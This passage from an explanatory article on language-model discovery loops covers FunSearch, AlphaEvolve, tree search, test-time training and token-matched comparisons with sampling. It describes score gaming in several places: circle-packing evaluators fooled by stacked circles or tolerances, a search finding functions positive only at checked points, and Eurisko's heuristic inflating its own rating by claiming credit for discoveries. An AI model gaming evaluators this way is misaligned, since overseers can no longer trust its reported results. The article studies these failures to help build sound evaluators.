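# Automated scientific discovery with language models that propose, programs that score and people who select

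## What is an automated discovery loop?

An automated discovery loop is a research method in which one program proposes an answer to a problem, another tests it, and the result guides the next proposal. The idea is about fifty years old, but it became much more productive around 2023, when researchers began generating proposals with large language models, which can write working code and revise earlier attempts. These loops have since found new constructions in pure mathematics and better rules for practical tasks such as packing items into bins.

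In a typical round of the loop, the *harness*, the software around the language model, takes a few earlier attempts from an *archive* of past attempts and their scores and puts them into the model's prompt. The model, acting as the *proposer*, then writes a new *candidate*, a concrete, testable proposal such as a program, a molecule or a method for training a neural network. In some systems, a team of model-driven agents is the proposer. An automated *evaluator* tests the candidate and returns a score. The harness adds the candidate and its score to the archive, and the next round begins. In most of these systems, the language model does not change during a run, so later proposals can improve on earlier ones only through what the harness puts in the prompt.

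Some candidates, such as hypotheses about the cause of a disease, cannot be scored by a program. Instead, a *judge*, which can be a person or another model, provides feedback by rating or comparing them, and sometimes a laboratory experiment settles the question. With either kind of feedback, a human selector reads the results and picks the few that deserve trust, more work or a larger test.

### Searching for a high score on a budget

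*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) defines the task for problems that have an evaluator. Each candidate is a program x, and a fixed evaluator E assigns it a number E(x), where higher is better. The goal is to find an x with a high E(x) within a budget of N evaluations. The loop writes candidates x₁, x₂, …, x_N one at a time, using the pairs (x, E(x)) already in the archive, and returns the best one. It isn't guaranteed to reach the highest possible score, which is unknown for most problems of interest.

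The tests have to be fast and use little compute because the loop runs so many of them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind that drew on the order of a million samples from a language model to get its results. The team typically ran 150 evaluators in parallel. At one minute per test, 150 evaluators get through a million candidates in under five days, but at one day per test they would need about eighteen years.

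Tests also have to be repeatable. A loop keeps the candidates that score highest, and if the scores contain random error, those candidates are disproportionately the lucky ones. For example, if a million equally good candidates are scored with normally distributed noise, the top score will be nearly five standard deviations above that candidate's true value by chance.

Finally, it helps if the score shows how good a result is. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch worked best when the score measured the size of an improvement. They considered theorem proving out of scope because they saw no way to give an incomplete proof an informative enough score.

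### Five circles in a square

For example, a discovery loop might search for a way to place five circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each candidate is a list of fifteen numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The evaluator checks that every circle stays inside the square and that, for each of the ten pairs, the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii. If the candidate passes, the evaluator returns the sum of all five radii; otherwise it rejects the candidate.

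A natural start is to put one circle of radius 0.25 in each quarter of the square, which gives a sum of 1. The fifth circle has to go into one of the gaps. A corner of the square has room for a radius of 0.25 × (3 − 2√2), or about 0.043, which gives a score of 1.043. The gap in the middle is larger. The centre of the square is √2/4 ≈ 0.354 from the centre of each big circle, and subtracting 0.25 leaves a radius of about 0.104, for a score of 1.104. This matches the record of 1.103553 for five circles in Packomania's catalogue, *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*.

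Suppose the loop reaches the corner arrangement first, and the proposer only makes small changes to the fifth circle's position. Every such change forces that circle to shrink, so every new candidate scores worse and the search stops, even though a better position is open in the middle of the square. The corner arrangement is a *local optimum*, a candidate that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

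What counts as a small change depends on the proposer, though. If the big circles can also change size, the corner arrangement is no longer a dead end. The big circle beside the small one and the big circle diagonally opposite can grow while the other two shrink to make room. Small steps of this kind can raise the total to about 1.057, still well short of 1.104. (The same adjustment explains why Packomania lists 1.00679 for four circles, slightly better than four equal ones.) Reaching 1.104 requires a jump, and language models are appealing as proposers partly because they can suggest "try the middle" in one step.

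The evaluator can fail too. Suppose it lacks the overlap check. Five circles of radius 0.5, stacked on the centre of the square, would pass every remaining test, and their radii would sum to 2.5, more than double the record. That score is meaningless, but it is the highest available, so a loop that follows scores will drift towards it. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Such omissions also occur outside toy problems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found evaluators in earlier published work that lacked comparable checks.

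Even a small tolerance can matter. In July 2026 the record for 26 circles rose from 2.635977 to 2.635983, a gain of about six millionths. An evaluator that accepted errors of one millionth, both between circles and at the walls, would let the radius of every circle grow by half a millionth, adding thirteen millionths to the score without a better packing.

A different weakness appears if the candidate is a program that is supposed to arrange any number of circles, but the evaluator tests it only on five. A program with the fifteen winning numbers typed in gets the same score as one containing a real method. People can tell them apart by running both on six and seven circles, where the best known sums are 1.2028 and 1.3065. This is a *held-out test*, which people keep out of the search and use afterwards to check whether a gain is real. It would not have caught the missing overlap check, because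 with the same faulty evaluator, a program that stacks its circles scores 3.0 on six circles and appears to generalise.

### From rules of thumb to language models

The earliest well-known discovery program had no evaluator in this sense. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a system, usually called the Automated Mathematician, that started with 115 simple concepts about sets and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to try next. According to one rule, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test may be more interesting. The program found very few examples of equal sets, so it loosened "equal" to "the same length", a rough precursor of the idea of a number. It went on to multiplication and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. It was not built to prove anything, and Lenat reported that on its own it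 had found no mathematics new to mankind. It could check a conjecture against examples, but it used its own rules to estimate whether a concept was worth having.

Seven years later, in *EURISKO*, Lenat explained why the first program had worked at all. It stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gives another sensible concept. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, most changes produced rubbish. Anyone searching through programs runs into this problem, because a random edit to a working program usually breaks it.

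Eurisko, the successor Lenat described in the same paper, could also invent and revise its own heuristics, and it did have something like an evaluator. Its most famous task was a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko designed fleets, made them fight simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, and drew design rules from the results. After some 1,300 hours of computing, its fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons, while most human entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

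Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and he thought that neither could have won alone. About every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, threw out heuristics that he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. His account gives him a larger role than the journalist George Johnson did, who wrote that Eurisko had designed the fleet on principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor".

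The winning designs mostly exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 crew a crew of 101, which left them with enough after the first hit. Whether that is reward hacking depends on what the score was for. The loophole was a good discovery for Lenat's purpose, which was to win the tournament, but it was worthless as naval engineering. One of Eurisko's new heuristics is a clearer case. It quickly reached a value of 999 on a scale that ended at 1,000, but Lenat found that it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. He eventually moved part of the code out of the program's reach.

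Evolutionary algorithms, which go back to the 1960s, take a simpler approach. They keep a population of candidates, score each one, give the high scorers more offspring, make random changes (mutations) to the offspring or mix two parents together, and repeat. Genetic programming applies this to computer programs and runs into Lenat's problem again. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that someone has to design a set of mutations by hand for each kind of problem, which is hard to do well. A language model trained on large amounts of human code can make the changes instead. Its edits follow the habits of human programmers, which makes them far more likely to run and make some sense.

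### FunSearch

FunSearch, published online in *Nature* in December 2023, replaced the random mutations with a language model. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid come back in at the opposite side. The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

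Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a skeleton program that goes through the grid in order of priority and adds each point that does not complete a line. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that gave every point a priority of zero. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of this function, the worse one first, and the heading of a third for the model to complete. The researchers' evaluator returned the size of the resulting set if the set was valid and no score otherwise. This validity check is the cap-set equivalent of the overlap check. To keep the search from settling into one local optimum, the harness ran several separate populations. Every four hours it deleted the worse half of the populations and restarted each deleted one from the best program of a surviving population.

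In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

A related result better illustrates how people and the program divide the work. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to determine the constant C. FunSearch found a construction that raised the best lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three, and found that cycling the three coordinates within any group left the construction unchanged. They restarted the search, limited to constructions with this kind of symmetry, and raised the bound to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had read the code. The best upper bound they cite is 2.756, so the range of possible values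 for C is still wide.

The main argument for searching through programs instead of answers is that people can learn more from a short program than from a long list. The construction behind the final bound consists of 237,984 vectors. Researchers would have learned very little from a list of that length, but a few lines of code generate all of it. Short programs can also be applied to larger cases than the ones the search used, which makes a proper held-out test possible.

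FunSearch's second main application was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, picks the bin with the least space that will still take the item. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a replacement on randomly generated problems, and the researchers then tested it on four standard collections that the search had not used. On the collection with the smallest problems, best fit used 5.81 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 5.30 per cent more. On the collection with the largest problems, the figures were 4.94 and 2.47 per cent. The search had used only problems of the smallest size, so the wider gap on large ones is good evidence that the new rule was not merely fitted to its training examples. The new rule uses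 the tightest bin only if the item fills it almost completely, and otherwise puts the item where the space left over will be big enough to use later.

Larger systems have followed, including Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In some, such as Farahbakhsh and colleagues' AgentDiscover, the model also decides which earlier attempts to look up and build on. But people still make three decisions. They choose the problem, and Lenat already thought this choice did much to determine the outcome, because Eurisko did best in fields that few people had explored and that a computer could simulate. They define the score, including the checks that make a candidate valid. And they decide which outputs to pursue. The FunSearch researchers, for example, saw a symmetry in one program and redirected the whole search towards it.

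## How does the search improve its candidates from round to round?

The prompt is usually the model's only source of information about earlier attempts, so progress depends on which past candidates the harness keeps and which it includes in the prompt. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025 as the successor to FunSearch, uses methods from evolutionary algorithms to make both choices. Other researchers have since tried different rules for choosing candidates, and some now train the model during the search.

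### One round of AlphaEvolve

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user writes the evaluator, which can return several scores, and supplies a first program for the search to improve. Comments in the code mark the parts that the search may rewrite, and everything else stays fixed. The first program has to run, but it can be very crude, with single-line functions that return a constant. The user can also add background material, such as equations, instructions or whole research papers.

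This preparation can take many months. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent that long uncovering hidden constraints and finding scores that guided the search to valid solutions.

In each round, the harness draws one program from the archive as the *parent*, the program to be changed, and several others as inspiration. The harness puts all of these programs into the prompt with their scores and usually their output. The user can supply alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and the harness picks among them at random to make the proposals more varied. A model also writes some of the instructions, which evolve in a separate archive.

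The model usually returns edits instead of a whole program. Each edit contains a section of the parent program's code and its replacement. In one example, a single response adds layers to an image classifier and changes how it is trained. Using edits lets AlphaEvolve work on files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines. Two Google models write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so the system can try more ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

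The evaluator then tests the new program in stages. It starts with a small test that catches faulty programs and moves on to harder tests only if the earlier results look promising. Suppose a full test takes an hour, and a one-minute test can reject nine candidates in ten. Testing a thousand candidates then takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000. However, an early test may reject a candidate that would have done well only in the full test. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions, so it can use on the order of 100 computer-hours to test a single candidate.

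Novikov and colleagues found that tracking several scores often helped even when they cared about only one. They guess that programs that do well on different measures also work differently, and that including a mixture of them in a prompt leads to more varied proposals.

### Keeping the best of each kind

In the last step, the harness updates the archive. If it kept only the highest scorers, they would soon all be small variations on one program. Novikov and colleagues write that two older remedies, islands and MAP-Elites, inspired their archive, but they do not publish the exact rules.

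Islands are separate populations like FunSearch's, so an early success on one cannot immediately take over the rest. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into kinds and keeps the best one of each kind, however badly it scores against the others. The user decides what counts as a kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples. A simple loop with both remedies looks like this:

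```
put the first program on every island
repeat until the budget runs out:
    island = pick an island
    parent = pick a program from island, favouring high scores
    others = pick a few more programs from island
    child  = model(parent, others, their scores)
    score  = evaluate(child)        # cheap tests first
    kind   = classify(child)        # for example, by length
    if child is valid and
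       (island[kind] is empty or score > score of island[kind]):
        island[kind] = child
    now and then, copy a good program to another island
```

The problem of packing five circles into a square shows what this can achieve. Suppose the archive sorts packings by the radius of the smallest circle divided by the radius of the largest, with one place each for ratios under 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.7, and over 0.7. Six candidates arrive on one island:

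| Candidate | Score | Ratio | What happens | Archive afterwards (low / middle / high ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four big circles, a small one in a corner | 1.043 | 0.17 | fills a place | 1.043 / empty / empty |
| 2. Five equal circles, one of them in the middle | 1.036 | 1.00 | fills a place | 1.043 / empty / 1.036 |
| 3. Number 1 with two big circles enlarged | 1.057 | 0.17 | replaces number 1 | 1.057 / empty / 1.036 |
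| 4. A less enlarged version of number 3 | 1.050 | 0.17 | discarded | 1.057 / empty / 1.036 |
| 5. Number 2 with its outer circles grown to 0.23 | 1.072 | 0.66 | fills a place | 1.057 / 1.072 / 1.036 |
| 6. Number 5 with its outer circles grown to 0.25 | 1.104 | 0.41 | replaces number 5 | 1.057 / 1.104 / 1.036 |

An archive with room for only one packing would have rejected the five equal circles, because they score less than the corner arrangement. But small changes can barely improve the corner arrangement, while a series of them can turn the equal circles into the record packing. Keeping both depends heavily on how the archive divides candidates into kinds. If it had sorted them by program length, these two could easily have counted as the same kind, and the archive would have kept only the corner arrangement.

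### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 either worked only in special settings, such as arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 47 are enough, or could not be applied recursively. AlphaEvolve's method, like Strassen's, can be applied recursively to break large matrices into smaller and smaller blocks, and it saves about 2 per cent of the multiplications at each level of 4 × 4 blocks.

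The candidates in this search were programs that look for multiplication methods by numerical optimisation, rather than the methods themselves. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points. It scored the program on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the share of starts that reached that number, so a program could improve its score without breaking a record. The evaluator also rounded the results to whole or half numbers to ensure the method was exact. The winning program came from 15 successive edits to the first one. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. The largest saving was from 66 multiplications to 63, for a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix. For two 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the best known count of 23.

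Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent and beat it in about 20 per cent, usually by a small margin. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. For 26 circles in a square, it raised the sum of the radii from 2.634 to 2.6358. One of the larger gains was in packing hexagons into a bigger hexagon, where it shortened the bigger hexagon's side by 1.5 per cent, from 4.000 to 3.942.

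The evidence from Google's own computers is stronger in one respect, because the company could measure the results in use. Jobs arriving at a data centre need processing power and memory, and a machine that has run out of one can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve used a simulator loaded with historical data to evolve a short formula for ranking the machines that could take each job. Google then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google installed it everywhere, the formula recovered on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

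AlphaEvolve improved a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Half of the matrix sizes that engineers used guided the search, and the other half were held out to test the result. The new rule made the operation 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also sped up a central step of a deployed model by 32 per cent and the code around it by 15 per cent, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. In a chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit, but Google's other design tools independently found the same unnecessary bits.

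Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, lists much larger gains. The system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent, and it helped a neural network find workable settings for a power grid in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. Quantum circuits it suggested had a tenth of the error of earlier designs. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced the extra data written to storage by 20 per cent. It took two days to produce a rule for managing fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months. Among businesses using the system, Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, Schrödinger made its molecular simulations about four times faster, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 per cent. The company selected these successes itself, and its report gives little information about baselines and none about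 failed attempts, so they don't show how often the method works. Google made the system available to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

### Sixty-seven problems, with the failures included

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, give a better picture of the success rate in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures too. The system rediscovered the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average, far less than the months in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, probably because a published mathematical problem already comes with an exact statement of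 what counts as a solution.

In *search mode*, one of two ways of using the system, each candidate is a program that searches for a good construction within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, starting from the best one found so far. Its score is that of the best construction it finds. This makes up for the slowness of language models, because one model call can lead to millions of tests that each take little compute. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do well early in a run, while those that make small refinements tend to do well later. The final record often comes from a chain of programs, which makes the search hard to interpret, although people can still study the construction itself.

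In *generalizer mode*, the program has to produce a construction for any size of the problem, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but a success can become a theorem. One such success concerns a finite version of the Kakeya problem, set on a grid with p positions along each axis, where p is prime and lines wrap around at the edges, as they do for cap sets. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The best earlier construction has the same two leading terms, so the improvement is only in the smaller terms after them.

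Another Google system, Deep Think, proved that the three-dimensional construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. In four and five dimensions, AlphaEvolve again refined only the smaller terms. The proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. The four-dimensional construction turned out to be close to one in the literature that the researchers had not given to the system.

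People contributed more to the work on Nikodym sets, a related type of set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and found a better construction, which beat the best known result. Tao wrote a separate paper about the new construction.

In search mode, the study improved AlphaEvolve's own earlier results on two *autocorrelation inequalities*. The first concerns the sum of two random numbers drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2. The sum falls in an interval of length 1, and the goal is to make the peak of its probability density as low as possible. A perfectly flat density would have a peak of 1, but mathematicians have proved that the peak is always at least 1.28. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known peak from 1.5097 to 1.5053, and the new study reached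 1.50317. The second inequality uses a ratio that would be 1 for a perfectly flat density, and the best value rose from 0.8962 to 0.9610, according to Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*.

Georgiev and colleagues also ran into reward hacking, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only certain points, the search could find functions that were positive at those points and negative in between. The form of the score also mattered. In a problem about cylinders that should all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the cylinders that touched, presumably because it gave near misses some credit.

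AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by a specialist in the problem than by a non-specialist. In one experiment, it searched for Nikodym sets in two dimensions, again aiming to use as few of the grid's q² points as possible. Without hints, it left out a number of points that grows roughly like q log q. The researchers then told it only that a construction leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It soon found constructions of that order without instructions on how to build them, and eventually matched the known result. This suggests that experts help partly by supplying a sense of how much better an answer could be, which nobody has for a problem that is truly open.

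More expensive models were not always worth the cost. On the first autocorrelation inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more, so running the cheap model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, at a few dollars in total. But the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate Nikodym constructions. Some runs with only expensive models did worse than runs with a few cheap ones mixed in, perhaps because the weaker models added variety. The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results within reach of current mathematics that nobody has had the time to work out, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

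### Tree search

An archive can also record which candidate came from which, so that the search becomes a tree with the first program at its root. The harness then has to decide which branch to extend next. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a version of PUCT, a rule from game-playing programs. It gives each stored candidate s the value

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and picks the candidate with the highest value as the next parent. Q(s) is the best score among the candidate's children, or its own score if it has none. P(s) is larger for candidates that rank higher in the archive. T counts all the expansions so far, n(s) counts those spent on this candidate and its descendants, and the constant c sets how strongly the rule favours neglected branches.

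For example, the corner packing scores 1.057 and the five equal circles score 1.036. If c is 0.1 and P is 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, the corner packing starts with the higher value, 1.124 against 1.069. After three failed attempts to improve it, its value has dropped to 1.090 and that of the equal circles has risen to 1.103, so the search switches to them. Game-playing programs usually average the results below a branch, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the maximum because a discovery needs only one good descendant.

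The exact rule may not matter much. In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared how well simple versions of tree search, evolution and other methods found equations that fit data, with the same budget for each. The width of the search mattered most, more than the choice of method. Width here means how much of the budget went into exploring in parallel instead of refining one line of work for longer, and the best width generally grew with the budget.

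SimpleTES, which Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, also uses a simple procedure that explores in parallel, refines candidates with feedback from the evaluator, and selects locally among the results. Across 21 problems, it set records in six fields using OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss models. It more than doubled the speed of a widely used program for LASSO, a statistical method that fits a model while dropping unhelpful variables. It also reduced the extra operations needed to run programs on quantum computers by 24.5 per cent.

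Ye and colleagues then trained models on the histories of successful searches. The trained models searched more efficiently on the same problems, and on new ones they found solutions that the original models had missed.

### Training the model during the search

TTT-Discover, built by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, does this kind of training during the search. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 candidates, 64 from each of eight parents, and then the system updates the weights once. A full run produces 25,600 candidates and costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

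Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is the wrong aim for a search that needs one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt a weight proportional to e^(β × score), scaled so that the average weight is 1. Attempts with weights above 1 become more likely, and the others become less likely. If three attempts score 1.0 and a fourth scores 1.1, a β of 10 gives weights of about 0.7 to the ordinary attempts and 1.9 to the best. A β of 50 gives weights of about 0.03 and 3.9, so the model learns almost entirely from the best attempt. A large β makes training unstable early on, while a small one leaves too little to learn from later, when improvements are tiny, so the system sets β separately for each parent. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state.

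The largest gains were in code for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. On a task from a programming competition, TTT-Discover's program took 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, against 4,531 for the best human entry. On three other types it cut the time by 12 to 38 per cent, even though the search had timed its candidates on only one type. The competition's organisers said the program's use of less precise numbers was allowed, but warned that it could cause errors in full-scale use. On a second task from the same organisers, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human. It beat the top score in a past programming contest by about 0.01 per cent (567,062 points to 566,997). In a biology task, removing noise from measurements of single cells, it raised the score from 0.64 to 0.71.

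In mathematics, Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the first autocorrelation bound to 1.50287 but fell short of AlphaEvolve on the second. They also made progress on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B. Subtracting each number in B from each number in A gives a list of differences, some of which may repeat. The question is how few times the most common difference can occur, as a fraction of n, when n is large. For the numbers 1 to 4, putting 1 and 4 in A gives four different results, so the count is 1, whereas putting 1 and 2 in A gives −2 twice. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best upper bound on the fraction from 0.380927 to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large.

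*ThetaEvolve* (2025) had already combined training with an AlphaEvolve-style archive, using a much smaller open model with 8 billion weights. After training on one problem, the model also made faster progress on others it had not seen. Its best result on the first autocorrelation inequality, 1.50314, came from refining AlphaEvolve's construction. Starting from scratch, it reached 1.50681.

Training adds to the cost, so more recent systems train less. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) updates only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger, fixed model writes the solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to improve the harness instead of the solutions.

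### Memory instead of training

In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and had the model keep two sets of notes. One set holds practical lessons, such as how to avoid a recurring error. The other holds the ideas behind edits that raised the score. For half of the new candidates, the harness picks one of these ideas and has the model adapt it to the parent program. For the other half, the model receives only the practical lessons.

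They replaced training with this memory in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve and compared the results in nine pairings of a model with a mathematical problem. Memory did better in all nine, though often only slightly. With gpt-oss-120b, it lowered the Erdős bound from 0.380876 to 0.380862. On three problems with a smaller model, it needed 83 to 85 per cent less computation and 48 to 58 per cent less running time, excluding the time spent testing candidates. Combining memory with training gave worse results than either alone on both problems where they tried it.

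The savings are large enough to be convincing, but the scores are less so, because Liu and colleagues took the scores for training from the original papers instead of rerunning those searches, and search results vary by chance. They did run the same searches with neither training nor added memory, and in two of the nine pairings these slightly beat the published score for training. So on some problems, most of the improvement seems to have come from the archive.

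| System | What changes during the search | Erdős bound (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues | archive | 0.380924 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 |
| AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues | archive | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
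| TTT-Discover, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | archive and weights | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Memory, Liu and colleagues | archive and notes | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

The 16-fold improvement is small compared with the gap between the known bounds. The best lower bound on the Erdős constant that Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite is 0.379005, so all the systems together have closed about 3 per cent of the gap that existed before AlphaEvolve. They have also closed about 3 per cent of the gap for the first autocorrelation inequality. Nobody knows how much of either gap a better construction could close, because the true values may lie just below today's records.

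## Is the search procedure better than sampling many answers?

A loop that samples thousands of programs from a model will usually end with a better program than it started with, but this improvement doesn't show that the archive or the rule for choosing parents helped. The model might have written the winning program without them if it had been sampled enough times. The obvious check is *independent sampling*, which means asking the same model for many answers without showing it any earlier attempts, and keeping the best.

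The gains could come from the search procedure, the model, or the number of attempts. Several teams tried to separate these effects in the second half of 2026. Most found that elaborate procedures add less than published comparisons had suggested, but there are exceptions, some of them large.

### Why equal proposals are not equal compute

Researchers usually compare search methods by giving each the same number of proposals. For example, *EvoX* (2026), which introduced one of the methods discussed below, defines the budget as a fixed number of evaluation steps. But the same number of proposals can cost different amounts, because providers charge for each *token* (a short word or piece of a word) that a language model reads or writes. The prompt for a fresh sample contains only the task description, while the prompt for an evolutionary proposal also contains the program to be changed and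 part of the archive, both of which grow during the run.

Suppose each sample uses 4,000 tokens and each proposal in an evolutionary search uses 24,000. If each method gets 100 attempts, evolution uses 2.4 million tokens and sampling uses 0.4 million. With 2.4 million tokens, sampling could make 600 attempts. The extra attempts matter when good answers are rare. If one sample in 200 reaches an excellent score, a batch of 100 has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 600 has a 95 per cent chance.

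The real costs are similar. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, went through the logs of 600 runs with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and added up the tokens behind every proposal. The runs covered three methods. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with islands and an archive, EvoX also revises its own selection rule during the run, and AdaEvolve adjusts how widely it explores. Each method worked on five tasks:

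- PRISM, scheduling work on servers that run language models
- Cloudcast, planning how to broadcast data at the lowest transfer cost
- ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner
- packing circles in a square
- the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points inside a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible

The researchers ran each of the 15 method-task pairs 40 times, with 200 proposals per run. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent samples per task.

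The average proposal used about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. A sample used between 4,100 and 6,000, so a proposal used about as many tokens as six samples. On the Heilbronn problem, an AdaEvolve proposal used 1.9 times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve one, so comparing them at equal numbers of proposals gives AdaEvolve nearly twice the compute. Counting model calls instead of proposals barely corrects this, because later calls have longer prompts.

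### The results at equal cost

Oved and colleagues then compared the evolutionary method with independent sampling, using the same number of tokens for each. In this table, a value of 1.05 means the evolutionary method scored 5 per cent higher.

| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 6.0 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
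| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 pairings. Sampling came out slightly ahead in one, by a margin that chance could explain. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23 to 28 per cent.

Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal proposals made less difference than the paper's title suggests, lowering the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. At equal proposals, sampling was already close behind on most tasks with about a sixth of the compute. Rerunning the winning programs led to a much bigger correction.

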